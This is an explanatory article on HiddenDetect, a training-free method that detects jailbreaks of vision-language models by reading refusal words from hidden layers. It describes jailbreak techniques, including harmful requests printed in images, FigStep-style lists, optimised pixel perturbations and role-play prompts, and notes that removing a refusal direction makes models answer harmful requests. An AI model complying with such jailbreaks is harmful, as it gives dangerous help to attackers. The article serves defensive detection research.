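# Training-free jailbreak detection in vision-language models with refusal vectors

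## How hidden states can reveal a harmful request

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers look for inputs that get past this training. One defence is to inspect the model's internal computation while it processes a prompt. This computation often shows signs of refusal even when the model goes on to comply, so a detector that finds these signs can flag the prompt before the model starts to reply.

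*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, ACL 2025) is the main detector of this kind that needs no training. It takes the vector that each layer of the model produces at the end of the prompt and converts it into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. It then measures how closely each layer's scores match a list of refusal words such as "sorry", adds up the matches over a run of consecutive layers, and flags the prompt if the total passes a threshold.

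### From an image and a question to the first word of the reply

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model with a simple design. Jiang and colleagues tested their detector on three models, including a later version of LLaVA. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a street and asks what colour the parked car is.

The image first goes through an image encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into a list of vectors. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). The language model cannot use these directly, because its word vectors have a different length and their numbers mean different things. A small projection layer converts each image vector into one of 5,120 numbers, the same length as a word vector. The model also splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector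 for each. It then joins the two lists into one sequence and processes the image as if it were 576 extra tokens.

Other vision-language models connect the image to the language model differently, and Liu and colleagues mention two more elaborate schemes. The detector only requires that the image connection be followed by a language model with a stack of layers.

Each layer updates the vector at every position in the sequence, and the vector it produces at a position is called a hidden state. Part of the update comes from attention, which lets a position draw on information from earlier positions but not later ones. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that the architecture imposes this restriction whatever the input. The last position is therefore the only one that can draw on the whole prompt, including the image, the question and any formatting around them.

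After the final layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities and picks the first token of its reply. It then appends that token to the sequence and runs again to pick the second.

The last position in a prompt is usually a formatting token, because chat models wrap each message in a template that ends with a few tokens marking where the reply should begin. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave harmful instructions to three text-only models with and without these closing tokens. Without them, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. Much of the decision to refuse seems to happen at the very end of the prompt, which is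 a reason to place a refusal detector there.

### Jailbreaks that use images

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Text-only jailbreaks include role-play scenarios, persuasive rewording and algorithm-tuned strings of odd characters. Images give attackers more options, and Jiang and colleagues sort visual attacks into two main forms.

In one type of jailbreak, the attacker puts the harmful content in the image. The image may show the request as printed text or depict the object it concerns, while the text prompt contains only a bland instruction to follow or complete what the image shows. A filter that checks only the text prompt therefore doesn't detect the harmful request.

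The second form uses optimisation. The attacker starts with an ordinary image, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's output, adjusts the pixels to make an unsafe reply more likely, and repeats the process. The resulting image can look harmless to a person. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), small changes of this kind got past the face detection and toxicity detection in Google's Bard chatbot.

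The two types of attack are not always distinct. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) divides its test attacks in much the same way, but HADES, an attack in its first group, both constructs an image and perturbs it. Another attack, UMK, optimises a text prefix along with the image.

The two forms of attack pose different problems for a detector that works on hidden states. If the request is written in the image, the model has to extract the text to answer it, so the harmful content must appear somewhere in the hidden states. With an optimised image, the harmful content is not guaranteed to appear there. The attacker has tuned the image for its effect on the output, and this tuning may also weaken the signs of refusal in the hidden states.

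### Reading a layer before the computation ends

The unembedding matrix normally acts only on the final layer's hidden state, but it can also be applied to earlier layers because their hidden states have the same length. If $h_l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ and $W$ is the unembedding matrix, $W h_l$ gives a full set of logits for the next token, as though layer $l$ were the last. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique, called the logit lens, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, using the language model GPT-2. In the largest version of GPT-2, the matrix turns a hidden state of 1,600 numbers into 50,257 logits, one for each token in the vocabulary.

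The results were surprisingly readable. Very early layers often gave nonsense, middle layers gave plausible guesses, and later layers refined them. Nostalgebraist tentatively suggests that each layer adds a correction to the vector it receives instead of building a new one. This tends to keep the layers in the same coordinate system, so a matrix made for the last layer still gives sensible readings for the middle layers.

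A model's intermediate layers can rank a word highly even if that word never appears in its reply. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for philosophy graduate students, one participant gave a Llama model the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

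Refusal words can also score well in one layer and then lose to other words a few layers later. The hidden state is a running sum of what the layers add, and safety training may have taught some layers to add a component that favours "sorry" or "illegal" when the prompt looks harmful. Later layers add components that favour the opening of a helpful answer, and if these outweigh the refusal component, the model complies. Jiang and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which the model has to balance safety against fulfilling the request in the final layers. They infer this from how the refusal signal rises and then falls across the layers, but they did not test it by altering the final layers.

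Earlier work on text-only models is partly consistent with this. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to separate malicious from ordinary prompts using the models' hidden states. Accuracy passed 95% within the first few layers, even in models that had never had safety training. Using the logit lens on a safety-trained Llama 2 model, they found that words with a positive or negative tone appeared at around layers 16 to 24 (of 32), and that later layers turned them into the opening words of an answer or a refusal. Versions without safety training showed no such words. On this account, a model learns to recognize harmful requests by reading text in general, and safety training then links that recognition to refusal.

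In the same experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that the early layers still separated jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones, but the words in the middle layers became ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect at the last position of the prompt, where the hidden states of harmful instructions that the model accepted were closer, on average, to those of accepted harmless instructions than to those of refused harmful ones. Information about harmfulness survived better at an earlier position, the last token of the user's instruction. A successful jailbreak may therefore weaken the refusal signal where HiddenDetect measures it.

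Two later papers give some reason to think that part of the signal survives a jailbreak. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, traced refusal in text models across layers and token positions, and report that an earlier pattern of activity often persists when an attack has suppressed the signal at the end. For vision-language models, *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports that replies to successful jailbreaks frequently still contain safety warnings, and that the hidden states of jailbroken prompts form a separate group from those of both harmless and refused prompts. A trained classifier can use any difference between these groups, while a list of refusal words captures only the part that shows up as refusal words.

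The lens's readings can also be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, because the intermediate layers aren't trained to work with the unembedding matrix (*The Latin Substrate*, 2026). *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in one model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was systematically biased towards some vocabulary items until almost the final layer. A high score for "sorry" on a single prompt therefore proves little. But a detector needs the score to be higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and a bias that affects both equally doesn't change that comparison.

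### What "training-free" means

Jiang and colleagues describe HiddenDetect as training-free, or "tuning-free". It leaves the vision-language model's weights unchanged and doesn't require fitting a classifier to labelled data. The detector uses hidden states that the model already computes when it processes the prompt, so it adds little computation.

The method still needs several things, starting with access to the model's hidden states, which researchers call white-box access. *SALLIE* (2026), another detector for text and images, also needs this access. A company that runs its own model has it, and so does anyone with an open-weight model, but a customer who receives only text from a hosted service does not.

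HiddenDetect also needs data. It uses a collection of harmful image-and-text prompts to find out which refusal words the model tends to use, and a dozen prompts labelled safe or unsafe to decide which layers to count. Setting a sensible threshold then requires examples of both safe and unsafe inputs. The paper's claim that the method generalises "without requiring labeled training data" is fair if "training" means fitting weights, but the detector still needs some labelled examples.

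### Measuring a detector

A detector of this type gives each prompt a score and flags the prompt as harmful if the score is above a threshold chosen by the user. At a given threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags.

In an invented example, four harmful prompts score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five harmless prompts score 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1.

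| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 25% | 0% |
| 5.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 75% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 100% | 60% |

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without picking a threshold, Jiang and colleagues use AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The example has four harmful prompts and five harmless ones, which make 20 pairs. The harmful prompt that scores 9 outscores all five harmless ones, those that score 7 and 6 outscore four each, and the one that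 scores 3 outscores two. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the arbitrary units of HiddenDetect's totals do not affect it. It also does not depend on how common attacks are, although their frequency matters a great deal in practice. If 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful and an operator picks the middle threshold in the table, the detector would catch 75 attacks but also flag 19,980 harmless requests.

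## Building the refusal vector and scoring a layer

HiddenDetect compares every layer with the same refusal vector, which has one entry for each token in the model's vocabulary. An entry is 1 if its token belongs to a list of refusal-related words, which Jiang and colleagues call the refusal token set, and 0 if it doesn't. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a list of 20, the vector has 20 ones and 31,980 zeros. Every word on the list counts equally, so the comparison depends heavily on which words are chosen.

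### Finding the refusal words

Jiang and colleagues start the search with harmful prompts that each pair an image with text, such as a picture of a dangerous object with the question "How to assemble this?" They collect the model's replies and use the words that recur most often in its refusals as the first version of the list.

For each prompt, they then apply the logit lens at every layer, inspect the five tokens with the highest logits and add any refusal-related ones missing from the list. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6 has 32 layers, so each prompt yields at most 160 candidates. They stop searching when they find few new words.

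This second stage can add words such as "illegal" that rank highly in a middle layer but never appear in the replies.

The description of the search gives no rule for deciding which tokens are refusal-related, so presumably a person decides. The stopping rule is also odd if the set of prompts is fixed, because the same prompt always gives the same hidden states, so a second pass would find the same tokens. The rule makes more sense if the researchers work through the prompts gradually and stop when further prompts add little.

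The search uses only harmful prompts, so the list can include words that also rank highly for harmless prompts. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) describes a safer procedure for text-only models, which queries each model with both harmful and harmless prompts and keeps the frequent first tokens that are distinctive of replies to the harmful ones. HiddenDetect compares harmful with harmless prompts only after the list is fixed, when it chooses which layers to count.

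In the conference version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues say that a key difference from earlier work on text-only models is that their search uses images as well as text. The images can affect the vector only by changing which words get onto the list, so a search with text-only prompts that found the same words would produce exactly the same vector.

### What the 20 words measure

The appendix to the paper gives a list of 20 tokens, which fall roughly into four groups.

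| Kind of word | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Apology or regret | sorry, Sorry, sadly, unfortunate, unfortunately |
| Harm or crime | crim, criminal, conspiracy, dangerous, deadly, explicit, harmful, illegal |
| Warning or disapproval | alarm, caution, warning, shame, shouldn |
| Unclear | contrary, Subject |

Some of these are word fragments, such as "shouldn" from "shouldn't". "Sorry" appears twice because the capitalised and lower-case forms are different tokens.

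Only the five words in the first row are typical of a refusal. The largest group names harm or crime, and these words could appear in a refusal ("that would be illegal") but also in a news report or a history essay. "Cannot" and "unable" are missing from the list, although Jiang and colleagues name both as examples of the refusal words that the search collects. The search as they describe it only adds words, so a word in the first version of the list should still be in the final one. Either they removed some words in a step they don't describe, or the examples were only illustrations.

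In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) quickly estimated whether a text-only chat model was about to refuse by adding up the probabilities it gave to certain tokens as the first token of its reply. Each model opens its refusals with a few stock phrases, so they chose one or two opening tokens for each family of models. They used only "I" for the Llama and Gemma models, as in "I cannot", and added "As" for the Qwen models, as in "As an AI".

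"I" works for this purpose because these models seldom begin an ordinary answer with it, although it isn't a sign of harm in general. It doesn't appear among HiddenDetect's 20 tokens, most of which would be a strange way to begin a reply. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) also uses the logits for the first token of the reply, including the one for "Sorry", to score the toxicity of text prompts. Both that method and the one based on "I" use the model's output, while HiddenDetect's list is better suited to the middle layers, where words about harm and regret can rank highly without being candidates for the next word.

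"Refusal signal" is therefore a loose name for what the list measures. If a layer ranks "illegal" highly, the prompt may simply be about crime, the model may have recognised the request as harmful, or it may be preparing to refuse. The last two can occur separately. Zhao and colleagues computed one direction in hidden-state space for harmfulness and another for refusal, and added each to the hidden states of harmless instructions in Llama 3. The refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. But they also designed a prompting task in which the two directions had opposite effects on the model's behaviour, which is hard to explain if both represent the same thing.

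Including both harm words and apologies in the list may help a jailbreak detector. A jailbreak has to stop the model from refusing, but it doesn't necessarily stop the model from recognising harm. If the apology disappears from the middle layers but "illegal" stays, a list that includes harm words can still catch the attack. But harm words may also score highly on harmless prompts that mention crime or danger. Scoring the harm words and the apologies separately on the same prompts would show how much each group contributes.

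Jiang and colleagues publish a single list of refusal tokens, although they tested three models. LLaVA-1.6 and CogVLM use language models that share a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, but Qwen-VL has a different one of about 152,000, which may split some of the words differently. Anyone who applies the method to a new model has to find the matching tokens in its vocabulary or run the search again.

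### The layer score

The logit lens turns a layer's hidden state into a logit vector, $z = W h_l$, which is as long as the refusal vector $r$. The layer score is the cosine similarity between the two:

$$F_l = \frac{z \cdot r}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Since $r$ is 1 at the refusal tokens and 0 elsewhere, this is the sum of the refusal tokens' logits. In the denominator, $\lVert r \rVert$ is the length of the refusal vector, which is the square root of the number of refusal tokens, or about 4.47 for a list of 20. The other factor, $\lVert z \rVert$, is the length of the logit vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared logits across the whole vocabulary.

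Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1. It depends on the direction of the vectors but not on their length, so doubling a hidden state leaves its score unchanged. This is useful because hidden states tend to grow from layer to layer as each layer adds its contribution, and a plain sum of the refusal logits would grow with them.

The formula can be rearranged to show what a typical score looks like. If there are $k$ refusal tokens in a vocabulary of $V$, then

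$$F_l = \sqrt{\frac{k}{V}} \times \frac{\text{average logit of the refusal tokens}}{\text{root-mean-square of all the logits}}$$

The root-mean-square measures the typical size of a logit, ignoring its sign. For 20 tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000, the square root is 0.025. If every token in the vocabulary had the same positive logit, the fraction would be 1 and the layer would score 0.025, even though refusal words would have no higher logits than other words.

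Real scores are about this small. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the method with a malicious query that asks for steps to perform the activity in an image and a benign one that asks how to learn it. Over the five layers they show, the scores peak at 0.020 for the malicious query and 0.007 for the benign one. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, a score of 0.020 means that the average refusal token had a logit 0.8 times the typical size, and 0.007 means 0.28 times. The small scores are not a problem in themselves, because the detector relies on the difference between prompts.

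The typical size of a score also depends on the vocabulary size. For Qwen-VL's 152,000 tokens, the square root falls from 0.025 to about 0.011. Scores from Qwen-VL and LLaVA are therefore not directly comparable, and a threshold chosen for one would not suit the other.

### An example with eight tokens

Suppose a vocabulary has eight tokens, and the first two are refusal tokens. The refusal vector is then (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), with length √2, or about 1.414.

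A harmful prompt gives the logits (3, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 1, 1) at some layer. The refusal logits add up to 3 + 1 = 4. The squares of all the logits add up to 16, so the length of the logit vector is also 4. The score is 4 / (4 × 1.414) = 0.707.

A harmless prompt gives the vector (0, 1, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0), which also has length 4. Its refusal logits add up to only 1, so the score is 1 / (4 × 1.414) = 0.177, and the detector correctly separates the two prompts.

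Adding 1 to every logit changes the layer score but not the model's probabilities. The model computes each probability by raising $e$ to the power of the logit and dividing by the total for all logits, so adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount.

| Logits | Probability of a refusal token | Sum of refusal logits | Length of logit vector | Layer score |
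|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: (3, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 1, 1) | 59% | 4 | 4 | 0.707 |
| Harmful, plus 1: (4, 2, 1, 1, 3, 1, 2, 2) | 59% | 6 | 6.32 | 0.671 |
| Harmless: (0, 1, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 9.6% | 1 | 4 | 0.177 |
| Harmless, plus 1: (1, 2, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1) | 9.6% | 3 | 6.32 | 0.335 |

The harmless prompt's score nearly doubles, and the gap between the prompts shrinks from 0.530 to 0.335. Adding larger numbers would move both scores towards 0.5, the score of a uniform positive vector in this small vocabulary.

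An offset shared by all prompts would mostly reduce the detector's contrast. An offset that varies between prompts is a bigger problem, because two prompts with the same chance of producing a refusal word would get different scores. Subtracting the average logit from every entry before computing the cosine would fix this. Both prompts in the example have an average logit of 1, and after the subtraction they score 0.5 and −0.25 regardless of the original offset.

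Very negative logits can also lower the cosine even when refusal becomes more likely. If the third token's logit, which has nothing to do with refusal, drops from 0 to −6 for the harmful prompt, the probability of a refusal token rises slightly, from 59% to 61%. But the change also adds 36 to the squared length of the logit vector, so the layer score falls from 0.707 to 0.392. In a real vocabulary, most tokens are irrelevant to any given prompt, and their logits can make up most of the vector's length.

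Arditi and colleagues avoid both problems by working with probabilities. Their refusal metric is the log-odds that the next token is a refusal token. In the example, this is 0.37 for the harmful prompt and −2.24 for the harmless one, with or without the added 1. They apply it only at the model's output, where the logits are meant to produce probabilities. In the middle layers, the logit lens can be poorly calibrated, and the probability of every refusal word might be close to zero. A cosine can still reflect small differences there.

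### The score as a direction in hidden-state space

The numerator of the layer score has a simple geometric meaning. Each token has its own row in the unembedding matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that row with the hidden state. If $w_t$ is the row for token $t$ and $R$ is the refusal token set, the sum of the refusal logits is

$$z \cdot r = \sum_{t \in R} w_t \cdot h_l = \Big( \sum_{t \in R} w_t \Big) \cdot h_l$$

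The sum in the last bracket is a vector with the same dimension as a hidden state. It doesn't depend on the prompt or the layer, so a program could compute it once and store it. The numerator measures how far each hidden state points in this fixed direction.

The numerator is a projection of the hidden state onto the refusal direction, but the denominator depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary. Two hidden states with the same projection can therefore get different scores if one of them also has strong positive or negative logits for unrelated words.

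Computing $z$ also requires choosing whether to normalise the hidden state first. The models that LLaVA builds on normalise the final layer's hidden state before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. They divide it by its root-mean-square size, then multiply each of its numbers by a separate gain learned in training. The formulas that Jiang and colleagues publish omit this normalisation.

The division would not affect the score, because the cosine ignores length, but the gains would change the hidden state's direction by scaling some coordinates more than others. Suppose there are only two tokens and the hidden state is (2, 1), where the first coordinate is the logit of a refusal token and the second is the logit of the other token. The score is 2/√5, or 0.894. With gains of 0.5 and 2, the hidden state becomes (1, 2) and the score drops to 0.447.

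Anyone who reimplements the detector should therefore use the same convention throughout. This is easy to get wrong with Hugging Face's Transformers library, a common tool for running open models, because for Llama-type models it returns the last layer's hidden state after normalisation and the earlier layers' states before normalisation. Code that multiplies all of them directly by the unembedding matrix would apply the gains only to the last layer. This could change which layers HiddenDetect counts, because it uses the last layer as the baseline for choosing them.

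### Directions computed from examples

The refusal vector is easy to confuse with the refusal direction, a different object that Arditi and colleagues studied in 13 text-only chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The refusal direction is a vector in hidden-state space, and no one has to choose any words to obtain it. The researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the hidden states of each group and subtracted one average from the other:

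$$d_l = \text{mean}(h_l \text{ for harmful prompts}) - \text{mean}(h_l \text{ for harmless prompts})$$

They computed this difference at every layer and at each of the template tokens that follow the instruction, then used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions to choose among the candidates. They chose the candidate whose removal from the hidden states most reduced the model's refusals of harmful requests. It also had to cause refusals when added to harmless prompts, and removing it had to leave the model's behaviour on harmless prompts almost unchanged.

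These interventions are the main strength of this work. When the researchers removed the chosen direction at every layer and position, the models answered many harmful requests that they normally refused. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore plays a causal role in refusal. A signal only has to accompany harmful prompts to be useful for detection, but evidence of a causal role gives some reason to expect that it reflects refusal rather than an accidental difference between the two sets of prompts.

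Arditi and colleagues also rejected any candidate from the last fifth of the layers because they wanted a more general feature. Directions that late can lie close to the unembedding rows of particular tokens such as "I" or "As", and removing one might only prevent the model from writing those words. HiddenDetect's numerator is a sum of unembedding rows, the kind of direction they were trying to avoid, although for different words.

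Each approach can miss things the other picks up. A difference between averages includes everything that separates the two groups of prompts, whether or not the unembedding matrix turns it into recognisable words. It can therefore capture signs of refusal that a word list would miss, but also differences unrelated to refusal. The harmful instructions in this study include requests for hacking tools and phishing scams, while the harmless ones ask for things like a speech or a grammatical analysis, so the groups differ in topic as well as harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues note in a summary of their work that people often use the refusal direction to predict whether a prompt is harmful, assuming that it represents harmfulness, although no one had verified this.

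The method needs more labelled data than HiddenDetect's word search because it requires both harmful and harmless prompts, but the amount is still modest. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the same method with 450 prompts of each kind.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, applied a similar idea to images. Their detector, NEARSIDE, uses pairs of prompts that have the same text but different images, one ordinary and one that they optimised to make the model produce harmful text. For each pair, they subtract the hidden state for the ordinary image from the hidden state for the attack image, using the last position of the final layer. They average these differences to get what they call the attacking direction. To test a new prompt, they project its hidden state onto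 this direction and flag the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold, which is halfway between the average projections of the two groups in the training data.

NEARSIDE's attacking direction captures the effect of the attack image, while HiddenDetect is supposed to flag a harmful request with or without an attack. NEARSIDE's training data pairs the same text with an attack image and with an ordinary one, and many of the texts come from collections of harmful conversations. A harmful question with an ordinary image therefore counts as benign in that data, as long as the model gave a harmless reply.

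The training data for NEARSIDE is also harder to produce. For each of two models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, Huang and colleagues used 500 pairs for training and another 1,500 for testing. They optimised the attack images against each model, then used two other models to check the replies. They kept only pairs where the ordinary image led to a harmless reply and the attack image to a harmful one, which ruled out many attempts.

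| | Refusal vector | Refusal direction | Attacking direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Jiang and colleagues | Arditi and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
| Length | One entry per token in the vocabulary | Same as a hidden state | Same as a hidden state |
| How to obtain it | Choose words from replies and logit-lens rankings | Subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones | Average the differences between attacked and ordinary versions of the same prompt |
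| Data needed | A collection of harmful image-text prompts | 128 harmful and 128 harmless text prompts, plus 32 of each for selection | 500 pairs per model, with attack images made for that model |
| Where it applies | Last position, over a band of layers | A layer and position chosen for each model | Last position of the final layer |

*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) rates the training cost of HiddenDetect as zero and that of NEARSIDE as medium, and notes that both need harmful data and access to the model's internals. The difference in training is real but not sharp, since NEARSIDE doesn't train a network either. Its direction and threshold are simple averages. But NEARSIDE computes thousands of numbers from labelled examples, while the only choice made in building HiddenDetect's vector is a list of 20 words.

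Learning from examples worked well when the test data resembled the training data. NEARSIDE classified an average of 83.1% of test inputs correctly for LLaVA and 93.5% for MiniGPT-4. But on one of the three LLaVA test sets, it caught only 43.0% of the attacks. Huang and colleagues found that the direction still separated attacks from benign inputs, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Moving the threshold raised the detection rate to 87.6%, although they chose the new value after seeing the test results.

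A word list is also easier to move between models. Someone can read it, remove a word that looks wrong, and look up the rest in another model's vocabulary. The numbers in an attacking direction only make sense in the model they came from, so moving it to another model requires a conversion. Huang and colleagues used 5,000 harmless prompts to learn one between the hidden states of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, but the results were uneven. LLaVA's direction classified 97.1% of inputs correctly in one of MiniGPT-4's test sets, while MiniGPT-4's direction classified only 64.3% correctly in one of LLaVA's, compared with 84.4% for LLaVA's own direction.

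## Choosing which layers to count

HiddenDetect adds up the scores from only a run of consecutive layers, called the layer band, because the early layers are hard to read through the logit lens and refusal words can become less prominent again near the end. Jiang and colleagues use twelve example prompts to decide where the band starts and ends.

### The band rule

They run six unsafe and six safe prompts through the model and compute the layer score $F_l$ for each prompt at every layer. They then average the scores within each group and subtract one average from the other:

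$$F'_l = \text{mean}(F_l \text{ for unsafe prompts}) - \text{mean}(F_l \text{ for safe prompts})$$

This difference is the layer's discrepancy. Jiang and colleagues call a layer "safety-aware" if its discrepancy is positive, meaning that its logits match the refusal words better on the unsafe prompts than on the safe ones. With their examples, the discrepancy stays positive after the first few layers. It generally rises with depth and then falls in the final layers.

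Almost every layer passes that test, so it can't narrow the choice much. The rule for the band sets a higher bar, which is the discrepancy of the final layer. In a model with $L$ layers, numbered from 0 to $L-1$, the band runs from $s$ to $e$:

$$s = \min\{l : F'_l > F'_{L-1}\} \qquad e = \max\{l : F'_l > F'_{L-1}\}$$

Here is an invented model with eight layers. The final layer's discrepancy is 0.04, so the other layers have to exceed 0.04.

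| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | 0 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Above 0.04? | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | – |
| In the band? | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The first layer to pass the test is layer 3 and the last is layer 6, so the band is layers 3 to 6. It includes layer 5, which fails the test, because the band covers every layer between the first and last that pass.

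The band depends heavily on the final layer's discrepancy. If that were 0.10, no other layer would exceed it and the rule would return no band. Jiang and colleagues don't say what to do in that case. If it were −0.02, the band would run from layer 0 to layer 6 and include layer 1, where the safe prompts score higher than the unsafe ones. Normalising the hidden states could also change the band. If it raised the final layer's discrepancy from 0.04 to 0.065 and left the others unchanged, the band would shrink to layers 4 to 6.

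Jiang and colleagues chose the final layer as the baseline because many of their unsafe examples get past the model's defences. They take this as a sign that the final layer is relatively poor at recognising unsafe content, so a useful layer should do better.

The drop at the end may also come from the choice of words. The final layer predicts the first token of the reply, and a Llama model's refusal usually starts with "I", which is not on the list. So the final layer could give "sorry" and "illegal" fairly low logits even when the model is about to refuse. To tell the two explanations apart, one could compute the discrepancy separately for unsafe prompts that the model refuses and those it answers. If the discrepancy falls in the last layers for both groups, the decline has more to do with the word list than with the model complying. Jiang and colleagues report only the average over all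 six unsafe prompts.

### The twelve example prompts

Each group has four prompts with an image and two with text only, so the presence of an image can't by itself produce a discrepancy.

| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| With an image | A caption about hacking, with a request for steps to perform the activity | Solve for x in an equation |
| | A caption about illegal online gambling, with the same request | Name the fruit to the right of the plums |
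| | A request for a pornographic story for the magazine in the image | Introduce a painting |
| | A printed heading about secret and illegal surveillance, with a request to fill in a numbered list | Identify any animal other than sheep |
| Text only | An urgent demand to learn how to manipulate medical records | Explain how to make a birthday cake |
| | A role-play as an unethical chatbot, followed by a question about ethnic cleansing | Describe a bunny in a field of flowers |

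The safe and unsafe prompts still differ in more than safety. Three of the four unsafe image prompts ask the model to expand on words printed in the image, while the safe image prompts are ordinary questions about what the image shows. Only the birthday cake question resembles the unsafe requests for instructions, and no safe prompt mentions crime or danger. A layer could therefore show a high discrepancy because it responds to a sinister topic or to an unusual prompt format.

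Two of the unsafe prompts also contain the word "illegal", which is one of the 20 refusal tokens. A layer may rank a word highly partly because the word has just appeared in the prompt. One could easily check this by replacing "illegal gambling operation" with a description that avoids the refusal tokens.

Several of the unsafe examples look like the attacks in the paper's test sets. The two captioned images follow the format of MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests conveyed through printed text, generated pictures or both. The numbered list follows FigStep, an attack that prompts the model to fill in an empty list printed under a harmful heading. FigStep also supplies the harmful inputs in two test sets, FigImg (images) and FigTxt (text only). Jiang and colleagues varied the formats so that the band would not be biased towards one kind of query, but this means that they chose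 the layers using the main attack formats that appear in the tests.

Overfitting is probably limited because the examples determine only two whole numbers, the first and last layers of the band. A classifier with thousands of weights would have far more room to overfit. But the paper's tests don't show how well the band would work if the developer had never seen the attack format. A harder and more informative test would be to choose the band with the text-only examples and evaluate it on FigImg.

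Jiang and colleagues use all of MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary image questions, as the harmless inputs in their image tests. They don't say where they got the safe image questions they used to select layers. Any that came from MM-Vet would be in both the selection set and the test set.

### Which layers the rule selects

For LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B, the rule selects layers 16 to 29, which is 14 of the model's 32 layers. Jiang and colleagues also tested CogVLM and Qwen-VL, but they give a layer range only for LLaVA.

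Hua and colleagues (2025) later compared detectors in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*. They used layers 22 to 26 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 18 to 24 for InternVL3-8B, both newer models, and kept 16 to 29 for LLaVA. They don't describe how they obtained the two new bands, but presumably they applied the same rule.

These bands are much narrower. Qwen2.5-VL has 28 layers, so its band covers 18% of them, compared with 44% for LLaVA. A misplaced boundary matters more with only five layers, since each makes up about a fifth of the sum. Because the widths differ, a developer also can't copy LLaVA's band to another model, even after adjusting for the number of layers.

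A plot of LLaVA's hidden states gives some independent support for its band of layers. Jiang and colleagues projected the logits for FigStep attacks and harmless MM-Vet prompts onto a plane with the refusal vector as one axis. The two groups overlapped in the early layers. By layer 10 the attacks had begun to shift towards refusal, and the two groups were furthest apart at layers 22, 23 and 24, near the middle of the band. In the final layer, many attacks scored lower on refusal than harmless prompts did.

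One sentence in the paper's description of the plot says harmless queries have the stronger refusal projections at layers 22 to 24. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts the sentence before it and the logic of the detector.

### Detection with and without the band

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the band matters by comparing three versions of the detector. One used all layers, one used only the layers in the band, and one used every layer outside it. The harmless inputs in every test came from MM-Vet.

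| Layers counted | FigTxt | FigImg | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the band | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.750 |
| All layers | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.960 |
| Band only | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.977 |

Counting the layers outside the band hurts detection most clearly on FigImg, where those layers don't separate attacks from harmless prompts at all. Adding them to the band's total mostly adds noise and lowers AUROC from 0.830 to 0.640. On MM-SafetyBench, the outside layers carry some information, and including them lowers AUROC by only 0.017.

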